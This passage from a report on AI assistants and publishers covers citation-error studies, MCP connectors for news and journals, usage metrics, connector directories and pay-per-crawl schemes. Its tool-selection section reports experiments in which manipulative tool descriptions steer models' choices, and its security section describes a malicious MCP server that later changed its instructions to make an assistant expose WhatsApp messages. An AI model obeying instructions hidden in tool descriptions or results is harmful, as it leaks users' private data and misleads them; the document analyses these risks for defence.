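In March of that year, two Tow Center researchers tested eight AI search engines for CJR, in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave each one excerpts from news articles and asked it to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong. A licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee that an AI company's product would cite that publisher correctly.

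The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attribution | 31% |
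| Major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details | 20% |

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assistants' makers have since replaced the underlying models several times, so these figures don't measure error rates in late 2026.

Sourcing problems were more common than major inaccuracies, and they seem to be the problems a server can best reduce. The server can send the article with its author, date and web address, so the model doesn't have to work out where the text came from or choose between copies on different sites. The model may still misread the article, leave out a qualification or fail to credit the source.

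Neither study compared articles from a publisher's server with the same articles found through web search, so neither can show how much a server would help. A publisher could test this by asking an assistant the same questions with its connector on and off, and having journalists grade the answers without knowing which were which. Der Spiegel's cards would suit this test because a grader can check each name and date against the scan.

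## Scholarly journals: licensed articles inside AI assistants

Most people who read a subscription journal don't pay for it themselves. A university library buys the subscription for its students and staff. To serve these readers through an assistant, a publisher has to know which university they belong to and which subscriptions it has bought. A news publisher such as Politico only has to check the reader's own account.

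Journals also depend on traffic differently from newspapers. A lost visit may cost a journal little advertising revenue, but librarians consider recorded use when deciding which subscriptions to renew. As with Politico's server, offering subscription articles through AI assistants removes nothing from public pages.

Researchers are turning to AI with or without such servers. COUNTER (2026), which sets the standard for usage reports, describes a survey by the company Kudos of 11,500 researchers and 200 librarians. The survey found that one in ten researchers now start with an AI tool, and another 25 per cent start in a search engine that includes AI answers. Librarians said the effect on usage figures was already putting subscriptions at risk.

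### How a question reaches a licensed article

Silverchair runs websites for scholarly publishers and sells them the software described here. It is also the source of much of the available evidence, so its claims need some caution. In February 2026, Silverchair (2026) launched the Discovery Bridge, an MCP server that connects publishers' articles to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. If a doctoral student asks her assistant about a new diabetes drug, the process is roughly this:

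1. The model chooses the connector and sends it a search query, as with any MCP server.
2. The server checks the publisher's subscription records to see what the student's university has bought.
3. It searches the articles, leaves out any that the journal has retracted, and ranks the rest.
4. It returns text from articles the student is entitled to read.

Checking the subscription is the hardest part. Journal websites often recognise a university by its network address, so anyone on campus can read without logging in. But ChatGPT's requests come from OpenAI's machines rather than the campus network, so the student has to prove her affiliation another way, usually with her university login. After a conference in early 2026, Silverchair (2026) conceded that publishers had no clear answers yet for complicated subscriptions or for anonymous access through an institution.

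With MCP, publishers also lose one of their defences against bulk copying. On a website, they can block a visitor who reads far faster than a person could. Jeremy Little, Silverchair's head of AI, said in the company's webinar *Beyond the Platform* (2026) that this doesn't work with MCP, because MCP is meant to let machines read quickly. That makes the login check more important.

The retraction filter addresses a weakness of general assistants, which often can't distinguish a retracted paper from a sound one. But it only covers what the server returns. The model may have learned a retracted paper's findings in training or may find a copy on the web. If the student asks about that paper by name, she won't learn from an empty result why it is missing, so a retraction notice might serve her better.

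### The pilots of autumn 2026

On 5 October 2026, Silverchair began a six-month pilot of Research Bridge, which makes content from several publishers available through a single connector (Silverchair, 2026). The publishers include the Royal Society, the Royal Society of Chemistry, the American Association for Cancer Research, the American Diabetes Association and Rockefeller University Press. Each publisher keeps its own access rules. Researchers have to switch on only one connector, and the model is more likely to use it because the collection is broad.

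Silverchair also built the server for a smaller test that Oxford University Press (OUP) is running from October to December 2026. Selected students and researchers at Harvard Library, the Wharton School and the University of Oxford can use ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to search material their institution has bought. The answers include links to the articles on OUP's website, according to OUP's *New pilot launched to connect trusted scholarship with AI-powered research* (2026). OUP wants to find out whether researchers use the connector, whether it improves the answers, and whether citations from a known publisher change how people check sources. It had not published results by early December.

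Large publishers are building competing channels. Wiley's AI Gateway, launched in October 2025, offers articles from several publishers through Claude, Perplexity and other tools, according to UKSG's *Wiley launches interoperable platform to power scientific discovery* (2025). Tay suggests in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* that publishers might prefer this approach to supplying articles for the central indexes that academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus have tried to build, because they worry that somebody might use the articles to train a model.

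Hansen (2026), in *Fall 2026 Conference Recap*, reports that librarians at the Charleston library conference wanted their licensed content to be available soon inside the AI tools that students and faculty already use. But in the May webinar, Andrew Smeall, who is responsible for product innovation at the publisher Sage, said there wasn't "all that much usage happening" for its MCP tools. Customers found that each connector worked a little differently, and in most cases Sage still gave them files to work with. Little said Silverchair's pilots had produced very similar results.

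### Reading that nobody counts

COUNTER's Code of Practice sets rules for how publishers count use, so that libraries can compare figures from different publishers. Its two main measures are requests, which count uses of an article's full text, and investigations, which also count views of information about the article, such as its abstract.

These measures assume the reader is on a site such as the publisher's own platform, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *There's an Elephant in the Room but Not in Your Usage Reports* (2026) explains. COUNTER also used to require publishers to exclude all bot use, according to Research Information's *Measuring Usage in the Age of AI*. The usual report may therefore record nothing when an assistant reads an article for a researcher.

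Suppose a library pays $6,000 a year for a journal and its readers make 1,500 requests, which works out to $4 per use. If 500 of those requests move to an assistant, the usage report shows only 1,000, and the reported cost rises to $6 per use. The journal now looks like a worse buy, although people are using it as much as before.

Sometimes the figures fall because people are reading fewer articles, not because reading of this kind goes uncounted. COUNTER has seen early indications that use falls more at libraries that have licensed AI tools, and says that students who read a generated summary often don't go on to the source. Some assistants may also have answered from an abstract or training data without opening the article.

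In a consultation reported by COUNTER (2026) in March, 97.5 per cent of respondents saw value in reporting use by AI systems separately. COUNTER published its rules the following month, in COUNTER's *Best Practice on Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (2026). They add a category called "Agent" beside ordinary human use and text mining, along with five new measures. In COUNTER's own example, an AI system uses seven passages from one article to answer a question:

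| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI responses generated | Answers to users' prompts | 1 |
| Total AI investigations | Passages, or information about an article, used in the answer | 7 |
| Unique AI investigations | The same, with each article counted once per session | 1 |
| Total AI requests | Passages used where the system could read the full text | 7 |
| Unique AI requests | The same, with each article counted once per session | 1 |

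Librarians will probably find the unique counts more useful when deciding on renewals, since the totals depend on how the software splits up an article. But even a unique AI request may be worth less than a human one. An agent can draw on 30 articles to answer a question that a person would have answered with three, and the person may read none of them.

So far the new measures are optional for publishers. Libraries get them only on request, COUNTER's auditors don't check them, and the standard views of the reports don't include them. COUNTER updated its Code on 30 June, but its July newsletter does not list the AI measures among the key changes.

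The rules also suit MCP poorly. COUNTER designed them mainly for publishers with AI tools on their own websites, and they count only the passages the system selects for its final answer. A publisher with its own chatbot can see which passages those are, but a publisher with an MCP server can't, because it never sees the answer. The assistant's maker would have to supply the missing figures. COUNTER says outside services should report use to publishers, but it can't force OpenAI or Anthropic to do so.

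Publishers could instead count the passages their servers return, but that would overstate use. If a server returns 20 passages and the model uses three, the count is nearly seven times the number used. Scott Bouchard of Silverchair warns that whoever runs the server decides which of these numbers a publisher sees.

### JAMA and Oxford University Press

There is more data on how AI affects journals' own websites, most of it from *The User Has Changed. Has Scholarly Publishing?*, a 2026 Scholarly Kitchen article by Stephanie Lovegrove Hansen. Hansen is Silverchair's vice-president of marketing and took the figures from the company's webinars. In the first ten weeks of 2026, roughly half the traffic reaching Silverchair's platform came from bots and other automated systems.

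The JAMA Network, which publishes medical journals, blocked all AI crawlers in early 2024. In autumn 2025 it let back in those that fetch pages for a search index or to answer a user's question, but not those that collect training data. Hansen reports that JAMA then saw visits from institutions, healthy reading times, and referrals from ChatGPT that rose towards the number from Google Scholar.

JAMA's experience suggests that a blanket block can reduce a journal's readership. But Hansen gives no visitor numbers, there was no comparison group, and ChatGPT's referrals may have risen partly because more people were using it. Silverchair also cites a 2025 study of news publishers by Zhao and Berman, which found that blocking generative AI bots could reduce total traffic by 23 per cent and visits by real consumers by 14 per cent. These figures may not apply to journals. Letting the bots in has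 drawbacks too. According to Silverchair (2026), traffic rose by 5 to 10 per cent at some publishers and by 25 to 50 per cent at others, enough to require extra server planning.

At OUP, visits became about 30 per cent longer on average while the number of referrals fell. Tanya Laplante, who runs its product platforms, thinks that casual readers now get their answers elsewhere while the most engaged ones still come. That is plausible, and it would raise the average even if nobody read more. For example, if 50 casual readers stay for two minutes each and 50 engaged readers stay for 12, the average visit is seven minutes. If 30 of the casual readers stop coming, the average rises by 31 per cent to 9.1 minutes, but total reading time falls from 700 minutes to 640.

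OUP also compared how often people clicked on results:

| Type of search on OUP's site | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 9% |
| AI-assisted search, first query | 14% |
| AI-assisted search, after follow-up questions | 40% |

People who ask follow-up questions are probably more determined to find something, so the 40 per cent can't all be due to the AI. These figures also come from a search tool on OUP's own website, where the article is one click away. People using ChatGPT may behave differently, and OUP's current pilot should help to show whether they do.

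Both cases show how AI search affects journals without an MCP server, but not how many readers a connector would add or take away.

### Charging for answers rather than training

In January 2026, a two-part series in The Scholarly Kitchen argued that publishers were wrong to pin their hopes for income on training licences. According to Silverchair's (2026) summary, a training licence is a one-time sale of something that loses value, while the lasting opportunity is to charge when an AI system uses an article to answer a question. Such a system needs new findings, corrections and retractions, so it has to keep returning to the publisher, which could earn something from each use, much as a musician earns from streaming.

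The revenue publishers have disclosed so far doesn't support this argument. Wiley told investors that AI licensing brought in $23 million in its 2024 financial year and $40 million in the next. Both years ended before it launched the AI Gateway, so a publisher can earn substantial sums from AI without such a connector. Sage reported little use of its MCP tools. As late as November 2026, a Silverchair executive said publishers were still "wrestling with how to drive revenue" from AI, according to Hansen. The argument is a long-run forecast, so this evidence doesn't rule it out.

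The two kinds of income are also less distinct than the argument suggests. A company that receives files from Sage can use them to answer its staff's questions for years. It uses the articles each time it answers, but Sage sees none of that use and has to charge for it in advance.

Companies look like the most promising customers. Bouchard says drug companies are asking the most pointed questions about what is available and what it will cost. Smeall has seen growing demand from corporate research departments, some of which used to buy one article at a time. Silverchair wants publishers to sell companies bundles on a subject such as biomedicine or aerospace, priced by how much they use.

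Universities are a harder case because they have already paid for the articles. Their librarians could reasonably object to paying again when a student reads them through ChatGPT. Bouchard fears that publishers will include MCP access in the subscription for free, as magazines once did with banner advertisements for print advertisers, and find it hard to charge for it later. He thinks a free service would have too little funding to keep its content current and its access checks correct. His employer would gain from a separate charge. A publisher might also be willing to give access away if that kept a university from cancelling its subscription.

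But connectors could also make cancellations more likely. Paul Guinnessy, commenting on Hansen's May article, warned that the remaining institutional subscriptions could disappear if everyone found research through ChatGPT. The risk seems greatest when an assistant can answer well enough using abstracts, preprints (early versions that authors post themselves) and open-access papers.

### Small societies, open access and readers without a university

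Many journals belong to scientific societies that could not easily build a server. These societies can join a shared one such as Research Bridge, but then someone else ranks their articles. Bouchard points out that a commercial publisher has an incentive to favour its own journals over a society's when either would answer the question. If the society's payment depends on how often its articles appear, the ranking also determines its income. A fixed annual fee avoids that problem but gives the society no independent measure of what its articles are worth.

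Silverchair presents itself as the independent alternative to the large publishers. It has no journals of its own to promote, but it would still control the ranking and the reports. A society would be wise to ask any operator for counts of what the server returned and what the assistant used, and for the right to test the ranking.

Assistants can read open-access articles without a subscription check, so these articles may well appear in answers more often than paywalled ones. But a publisher that lets anyone reuse its articles with credit, as PLOS does, has little to sell when an assistant answers a question, and it still has to pay for the bots' visits. Silverchair says that open repositories report weekly disruptions from aggressive bots.

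Companies other than the publisher may also earn money from open-access articles. According to Knowledgespeak, the research tool Scite supplies open-access papers through an MCP server that only paying subscribers can use. The papers remain free at their source, so subscribers are paying for convenience and for Scite's information on how later studies cite each paper.

People without a university login have the most to lose. Many libraries let members of the public read journals on their premises, and network-address access lets them do so without a university account. Conrad (2026), in *Ask the Technology Providers*, reports that network-address access also remains vital for alumni who have no login. A connector that requires a university login shuts out both groups. OUP's pilot also requires ChatGPT Edu, which a university has to provide.

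These readers lose nothing as long as network-address access remains available alongside the new route. But Conrad's panel said this kind of access was failing more often, partly because agents were becoming more active. One panellist, from the library supplier EBSCO, recommended keeping it and adding university logins as a fallback, a combination that EBSCO says raised use by a median of 23 per cent across 1,400 institutions. If publishers move to logins alone, a visitor at a library computer could lose access to articles the library has paid for.

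## The connector directories of ChatGPT and Claude: who decides which source is used

A newspaper or journal with an MCP server still depends on the company that runs the assistant. MCP standardises the messages between the server and the assistant, but the company decides which servers to list in its directory, which tools to provide by default, and how to show results. The model then usually selects which of the available tools to call. A publisher can lose readers at any of these points even if its server works correctly.

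A server doesn't have to be in a directory to work. In Claude, users can open the settings, paste the server's address and log in. But they first have to know the server exists, so most will probably never use one that isn't listed.

### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT at its developer conference in October 2025. The apps used MCP servers, and some had their own interface. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced on 17 December that all developers could submit apps and that ChatGPT now had an app directory. TechBriefly's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT app submissions* (2025) reported that users could browse featured apps or search for any published one.

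Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Now Allows Developers to Propose Apps to ChatGPT* describes the rules at launch. Developers had to publish a privacy policy, request only the information their app needed, and respect other companies' terms when using their content. ChatGPT showed users what types of data an app might receive before they connected it. Developers could earn money by linking to their own websites to sell physical goods. OpenAI was still exploring other options, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

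The rules suited shops better than newspapers. In early 2026, a developer asked about a paid MCP server in *ChatGPT App Store is open for submissions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, said that an app that mainly gives access to a subscription service would probably not qualify for a public listing, even if it sold nothing inside ChatGPT. This is a problem for connectors that serve paying subscribers, but not for those that need only a free account, like Der Spiegel's. Politico was testing a subscriber connector in ChatGPT by November, so either OpenAI has relaxed the rule or Politico's testers connect without a public listing.

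Another developer in the thread had waited 25 days for a review. He complained that the directory had hardly grown and that most of its apps came from large software companies, such as Slack and Booking.com. This is one person's impression of the directory's first months.

OpenAI now calls the listings plugins, the name it used for an earlier product in 2023. Its *Plugin guidelines* apply to MCP servers and to plugins that contain only "skills", which are instructions for the model. People can use the plugins in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI still reviews each plugin before publishing it.

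### Anthropic's directory

In July 2025, Anthropic described its directory as a place to "showcase the best" MCP servers. Developers filled in a form, and Anthropic contacted those whose servers it considered a good fit. The directory is now broader, and Anthropic labels the servers in it "verified" or "community". It warns that verification is not a security audit.

According to Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ*, a listing is free and always will be. All developers go through the same review, nobody gets a faster one, and Anthropic does not recommend one connector over another. The most common reason for rejection is missing labels that show whether a tool only reads data or can also change or delete it. Anthropic attributes 30 per cent of rejections to these missing labels, which a small publisher could add in minutes.

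Other rules restrict how a publisher can earn money. Unless it has given written permission, Anthropic does not list connectors that include advertisements, sponsored content or paid product placements, or that carry out financial transactions for users. Without that permission, the fictional Northport Gazette could not show advertisements beside an article in Claude or sell individual articles through its connector, but it could still serve existing subscribers. The advertising ban also protects users, because a model could easily treat a paid recommendation in a tool's result as ordinary information.

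Anthropic can refuse or remove a listing at any time and for any reason. A publisher that gains many readers through Claude therefore has little protection if Anthropic removes its listing.

Claude can also suggest connectors during a conversation. Anthropic automatically makes every listed connector eligible to be suggested and ranks the directory by usage. If a user asks about energy policy and Claude suggests one of five suitable connectors, it in effect recommends that one over the other four. Anthropic's promise probably means that no company can get special treatment, which is valuable but doesn't give every source an equal chance.

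Anthropic also learns more from the directory than any publisher in it, because it collects everything the assistant sends to a server and receives back in each tool call. The Gazette sees only the searches of its own archive, while Anthropic can see which subjects people search for across all connectors and which servers return useful results.

### Use and concentration

The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls through OpenAI reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. OpenAI had only begun publishing approved apps in January, so the growth probably started from a very low level. Resend, an email service for software developers, passed one million calls in a month. A modest number of automated agents could produce that volume, which is about 23 calls a minute.

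Neither figure shows how the calls are divided among the listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could work this out because the calls pass through their systems. The best public evidence is still Rosenblat and colleagues' count of GitHub stars. The top tenth of servers held 88.3 per cent of the stars, and three categories held 72.6 per cent: web and computer automation, software engineering, and databases and search.

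None of the ten most-starred servers came from a publisher. The top server, Browser Use, had 61,000 stars. It lets an agent operate ordinary websites, even if the sites' owners don't offer a server. Rosenblat and colleagues think such browsing is popular partly because many services have no usable API or restrict access to it. They also think several leading servers offer some protection against gatekeepers, because they can run on a user's own computer or connect to many competing services.

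The study did not cover hosts and came out before ChatGPT's directory opened. Rosenblat and colleagues propose that popular servers publish their usage figures, rate limits and refusals of access, so that regulators can spot bottlenecks early. Similar figures from hosts would be even more useful because they would show which servers the assistants skip.

### How models choose among similar tools

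Experiments suggest that a model's choice among similar tools can depend heavily on how the tools' owners describe them. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 test questions, each with one suitable tool. They gave the model two copies of the tool and changed the description of only one. They ran each question with the copies in both orders, because order alone has a large effect. When the descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent.

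The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited copy as the original.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective one and the model should call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says the tool is "actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Says OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Says over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
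| Makes the description longer | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds examples of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Combines all of these | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The researchers then compared the edited descriptions with one another on ten models. Telling the model to prefer the tool was highly effective on all of them. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was the most sensitive and used tools described this way about 17 times as often as their competitors. The choice didn't harm users in the experiment because the two copies did the same job, but in a real directory a model could choose a worse source because its description exaggerates.

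Models also choose some tools over others when nobody tries to influence them. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five real APIs. The APIs in each group could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. The researchers wrote 100 questions for each group and asked each question five times, changing the order of the APIs so that each appeared first once.

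They measured bias by comparing the model's choices with an even split:

bias = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of APIs and Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to API i. Suppose a model divides its calls among five weather services at 55, 20, 15, 5 and 5 per cent. An even split would give each 20 per cent, so the differences are 35, 0, 5, 15 and 15 points. They add up to 70 points, and half of that is 35, which gives a bias of 0.35. This means 35 per cent of the calls would have to go to a different service to make the split even. The same calculation gives the bias towards positions in the list.

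| Model | Bias towards particular APIs | Bias towards positions in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely an API's description matched the question in meaning. But together, the seven features the researchers measured explained less than 40 per cent of the variation. Some preferences remained even after they scrambled the names and descriptions, so a server's owner can't always find out why a model doesn't choose it.

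Familiarity from training can also help a source. The researchers trained a small Qwen model further on text full of references to one API, and that API's share of the calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent, still below an even share of 20 per cent. A famous newspaper might have a similar advantage over a local one because models have seen its name more often, but the experiment did not test this.

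These results may not hold for the assistants of late 2026, because all the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Blankenstein and colleagues found that larger models were less biased than smaller ones, which suggests newer models may be less biased too, but the result for o4-mini is a reason not to assume so.

### What this means for small sources

Choosing a tool is much like ranking search results. In both cases, a company's software decides which of many sources a person reaches, being first is a large advantage, and owners have a strong reason to write whatever the software rewards. Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a site's own pages, so owners filled their pages with popular keywords. Google did better by also counting links from other sites, which were harder to fake.

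Faghih and colleagues recommend a similar solution for tools. A trusted third party or a decentralised system would give models a record of how each tool had performed for other agents. Anthropic's usage ranking also draws on more than the owner's own description. But ranking by usage favours sources that are already popular. A new local archive that nobody has found yet has no usage, so it may remain hard to find.

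Specialist sources may do better than this suggests, because matching the question matters so much. If someone asks about Northport's trams, the Gazette's description, which mentions Northport, should match better than a national newspaper's. Small sources that cover the same subjects as large ones are probably most at risk.

People also see less of the choice between sources than they do with a search engine. A results page shows several links, and a reader who distrusts the first can click another. An assistant may consult one archive and give one answer without showing which others were available. It can call several tools and compare their results, but that takes more time and money.

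Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple remedy for bias between equivalent tools. A small model picks out the tools that can do the job, and the system chooses one of them at random. In their test, over 99 per cent of the tools the model picked were suitable, and it found 89 per cent of the suitable ones. Choosing at random makes sense for weather services that report the same temperature. Newspapers, however, differ in accuracy, political outlook and what they consider important, so a random choice is not obviously fair or useful. For news, the host has to decide what makes a good mix of sources, much as an editor would.

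### Portable data and the freedom to leave

A host has less power over sources if its users can easily switch to another assistant. In *Protocols and Power*, the AI Disclosures Project argues that MCP helps make switching easier. As models become more alike, AI companies increasingly compete on what they know about each user, including her files, projects and past conversations. The more she uses one assistant, the more useful it becomes and the more she loses by leaving. With MCP, she can connect another assistant to the same email account, documents and newspaper archives.

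Her conversation history and the assistant's memory of her may still be left behind. When the project published its brief in August 2025, OpenAI did not let other developers read ChatGPT's memories through an API, even if the user agreed. The project suggests that an assistant could act as an MCP server and offer its memory to other assistants, or that users could keep this memory in a separate service that several assistants share.

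AI companies have little reason to allow this voluntarily. The project therefore calls on regulators to confirm that existing rights to move personal data cover an assistant's memory. As a fallback, it suggests that forcing users to keep their memories with one company could count as illegal tying under competition law. It points to European banks, which must give licensed companies free access to account data. It also calls for rules to keep private conversations out of targeted advertising, because portable memories could include medical or financial details.

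Portability would help publishers too. The Gazette can use the same server for Claude and ChatGPT, so if one company removes the Gazette's listing, the paper can still use the server with the other assistant.

But the threat of losing users works only if they notice that a source is missing. Someone who has never heard of the Gazette won't leave an assistant for failing to consult it. Switching assistants may also change less than a user expects, since Blankenstein and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba tended to favour the same APIs. Portability therefore seems a better defence against bad terms or high prices than against a narrow choice of sources.

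### Who governs MCP

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) said its purpose was to keep the development of AI agents transparent and collaborative. By May 2026, it had 190 member organisations.

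The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but not on MCP's technical design. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists eight people, from AWS, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify. Bloomberg publishes news, but its representative manages AI platform products. Small website owners have no representative of their own.

MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Under the project's governance rules, their seats belong to individuals, not companies, and anyone can propose a change. The two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers below them. The lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic and took the role in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The core maintainers include Clare Liguori of AWS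 and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

People from Anthropic thus still have considerable influence over the protocol, but there are some checks on it. The lead maintainers have to explain their reasoning publicly, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve changes to the governance rules. The licence also lets anyone copy the specification and develop a separate version, although that would help little unless the major assistants adopted it.

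OpenAI and Anthropic decide which servers to list in their directories, under their own terms. The protocol's maintainers decide how a host and a server exchange messages, so even perfectly impartial maintainers could not make the directories neutral. The foundation has no authority over whether Anthropic refuses a listing or OpenAI features an app.

*How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), an essay from the same project as *Protocols and Power*, compares this with Android, Google's open-source phone software. Google's power came mainly from the products around that software. Manufacturers that wanted Google's app store also had to install its other apps and make some of its services the default. Many other companies' apps came to depend on those services. The European Union fined Google 4.34 billion euros in 2018 over these practices.

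According to the essay, something similar could happen with AI agents. OpenAI's web search runs on OpenAI's own servers, while a call to an outside MCP server takes longer because it has to travel there and back. This gives developers a reason to use OpenAI's tools. A publisher's connector therefore competes with the assistant's built-in web search, which may be faster and needs no separate connection. The essay suggests letting developers run their MCP servers in the AI company's cloud, next to the agent, which would remove most of the delay.

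Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, is less worried. In an interview quoted in the essay, he said that one company's version of a standard can become dominant because it is the best, and gave the example of Kubernetes, which manages other programs in data centres. He may be right about software that engineers can test and compare. Ordinary users have more difficulty judging whether their assistant has chosen the best source, because they rarely see the answer another source would have produced.

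### Security as a reason to review servers

Hosts have a good reason not to list every server. A model reads a tool's description and results as text and may follow instructions hidden in them. If the user has also connected her email, a malicious server might get the model to reveal her messages. Even a server that handles no private data, such as an archive that only returns old articles, could mislead the model, so a host has reason to check the Gazette as well.

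The US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that MCP had spread faster than its security had developed. Many servers do not check who is using them, logs are often poor or missing, and the protocol cannot enforce its own safety advice. The agency describes a demonstration in which a malicious server appeared harmless at installation, then changed its instructions and got an assistant to expose WhatsApp messages that the assistant could reach through a separate, trusted server.

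A single review before listing would miss a change like that, which supports the hosts' demand for the power to remove a server quickly, possibly before hearing the owner's side. Checks can also protect honest publishers from competitors that cheat. Anthropic reviews how developers name and describe their tools and requires accurate descriptions. Strict enforcement would make a false claim to be the most effective tool much less useful.

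The security argument justifies checking how a server behaves, what data it requests and whether its description is honest. It doesn't justify letting a host remove a safe archive for any reason, or ranking popular servers higher. Bans on payments may be reasonable while fraud is hard to detect, but they stop publishers from selling articles. Hosts could separate security decisions from the others by telling developers why they refused a listing, offering an appeal, and publishing how they rank and suggest connectors. In urgent cases, they could remove the server first and hear the appeal afterwards.

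The NSA advises organisations to audit the servers they use and keep their own lists of approved ones, for example with the MCP project's registry software. A university library or an association of local newspapers could do the same for its readers. But readers would still have to add each server by hand unless the assistant's maker accepted the list.

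## Cloudflare, TollBit and Microsoft: charging machines for content

A publisher can charge machines for reading its ordinary web pages without being listed in an assistant's directory, but it must identify the machines, block those that don't pay and collect very small sums from the rest. Cloudflare can do all this for the more than 20 per cent of websites behind its network, because requests to those sites reach its servers first.

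### A refusal with a price on it

HTTP has long had a code, 402, that means "payment required", but hardly anybody used it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) announced a private beta of a payment system that does. If the fictional Northport Gazette charged one cent a page, the process would be:

1. An AI company's crawler requests the 1958 article about the trams.
2. Cloudflare refuses with code 402 and gives the price in a header, `crawler-price: USD 0.01`.
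3. The crawler requests the page again with the header `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`, which means that its operator agrees to pay.
4. Cloudflare sends the article and confirms the charge.
5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the Gazette.

A crawler can avoid the refusal by stating in its first request the most it will pay. If it offers two cents for a page priced at one cent, it pays one cent.

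Cloudflare also has to know who is sending each request, or one company could run up charges in another's name. In a method called Web Bot Auth, the crawler's operator publishes a cryptographic key and registers it with Cloudflare, and the crawler signs each request in a way that only the key's owner can.

For each crawler, the publisher can choose to allow free access, require payment or block it. At launch, the publisher could set only one price for the whole site, so a year-long investigation cost the same as a weather report. The publisher could also choose to charge a crawler whose operator had no Cloudflare account. This blocked the crawler but let its operator know that it could pay for access in future.

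### Paying for uses instead of crawls

A year later, Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value" in *Making AI search smarter*. An AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare therefore began turning pay per crawl into Pay Per Use, starting with two small AI search companies. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results and tells them which queries led to it. You.com lets agents buy a single piece of premium content when they need it.

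Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September 2026. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payments, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026). This ties payment more closely to the value of the content, but the publisher depends on the buyer's own count, because Cloudflare can see a crawl but not what an AI company later does with a stored copy. Journals have the same problem when they try to count reading inside assistants.

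Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway covers more than crawling. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) explains that a seller can put a price on a web page, a dataset, an API or an MCP tool. The gateway uses x402, an open payment standard named after HTTP status code 402. Buyers don't need a contract with the seller, and they pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Sellers can charge less than a cent, whereas with older payment systems, collecting such a small payment cost more than it was worth.

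Publishers use the standard, but only on a small scale. Cloudflare says companies including Ceramic.ai and the investor network Stocktwits already charge agents through the gateway. The gateway is in closed beta, and only sellers in the United States can apply. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services began letting publishers that use its CloudFront delivery network charge agents per request, according to The Defiant.

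The gateway could supply the payment method that MCP lacks, so the Gazette could charge two cents for each call to `search_articles`. But Anthropic's directory rules restrict such payments, so the early customers will more likely be developers who run their own agents than ordinary users of Claude.

### TollBit, a terms file and Microsoft's marketplace

TollBit, which monitors bots and licenses content, sells publishers a paywall for machines. The publisher's site redirects bots to the paywall instead of serving them the page. TollBit also offers MCP and NLWeb products that let an agent search a publisher's content instead of fetching one page after another. A paid query to the Gazette would work much like the subscriber's query in the earlier example, except that the agent's developer would pay for each query at a price agreed in advance.

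With Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a publisher posts a machine-readable file with the terms on which bots may use its content. The file can set conditions, whereas robots.txt only lets a site say yes or no. Bots can ignore the file, so the publisher still needs Cloudflare, TollBit or a lawyer to enforce the terms.

The publisher can use the same file to join the RSL Collective, which wants to sell AI companies one licence for all its members' content at a single price. The Reuters Institute reported in 2026 that the collective had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press, People Inc. and Reddit. Members were still reviewing the licensing plan, so the collective licence had not yet earned them anything.

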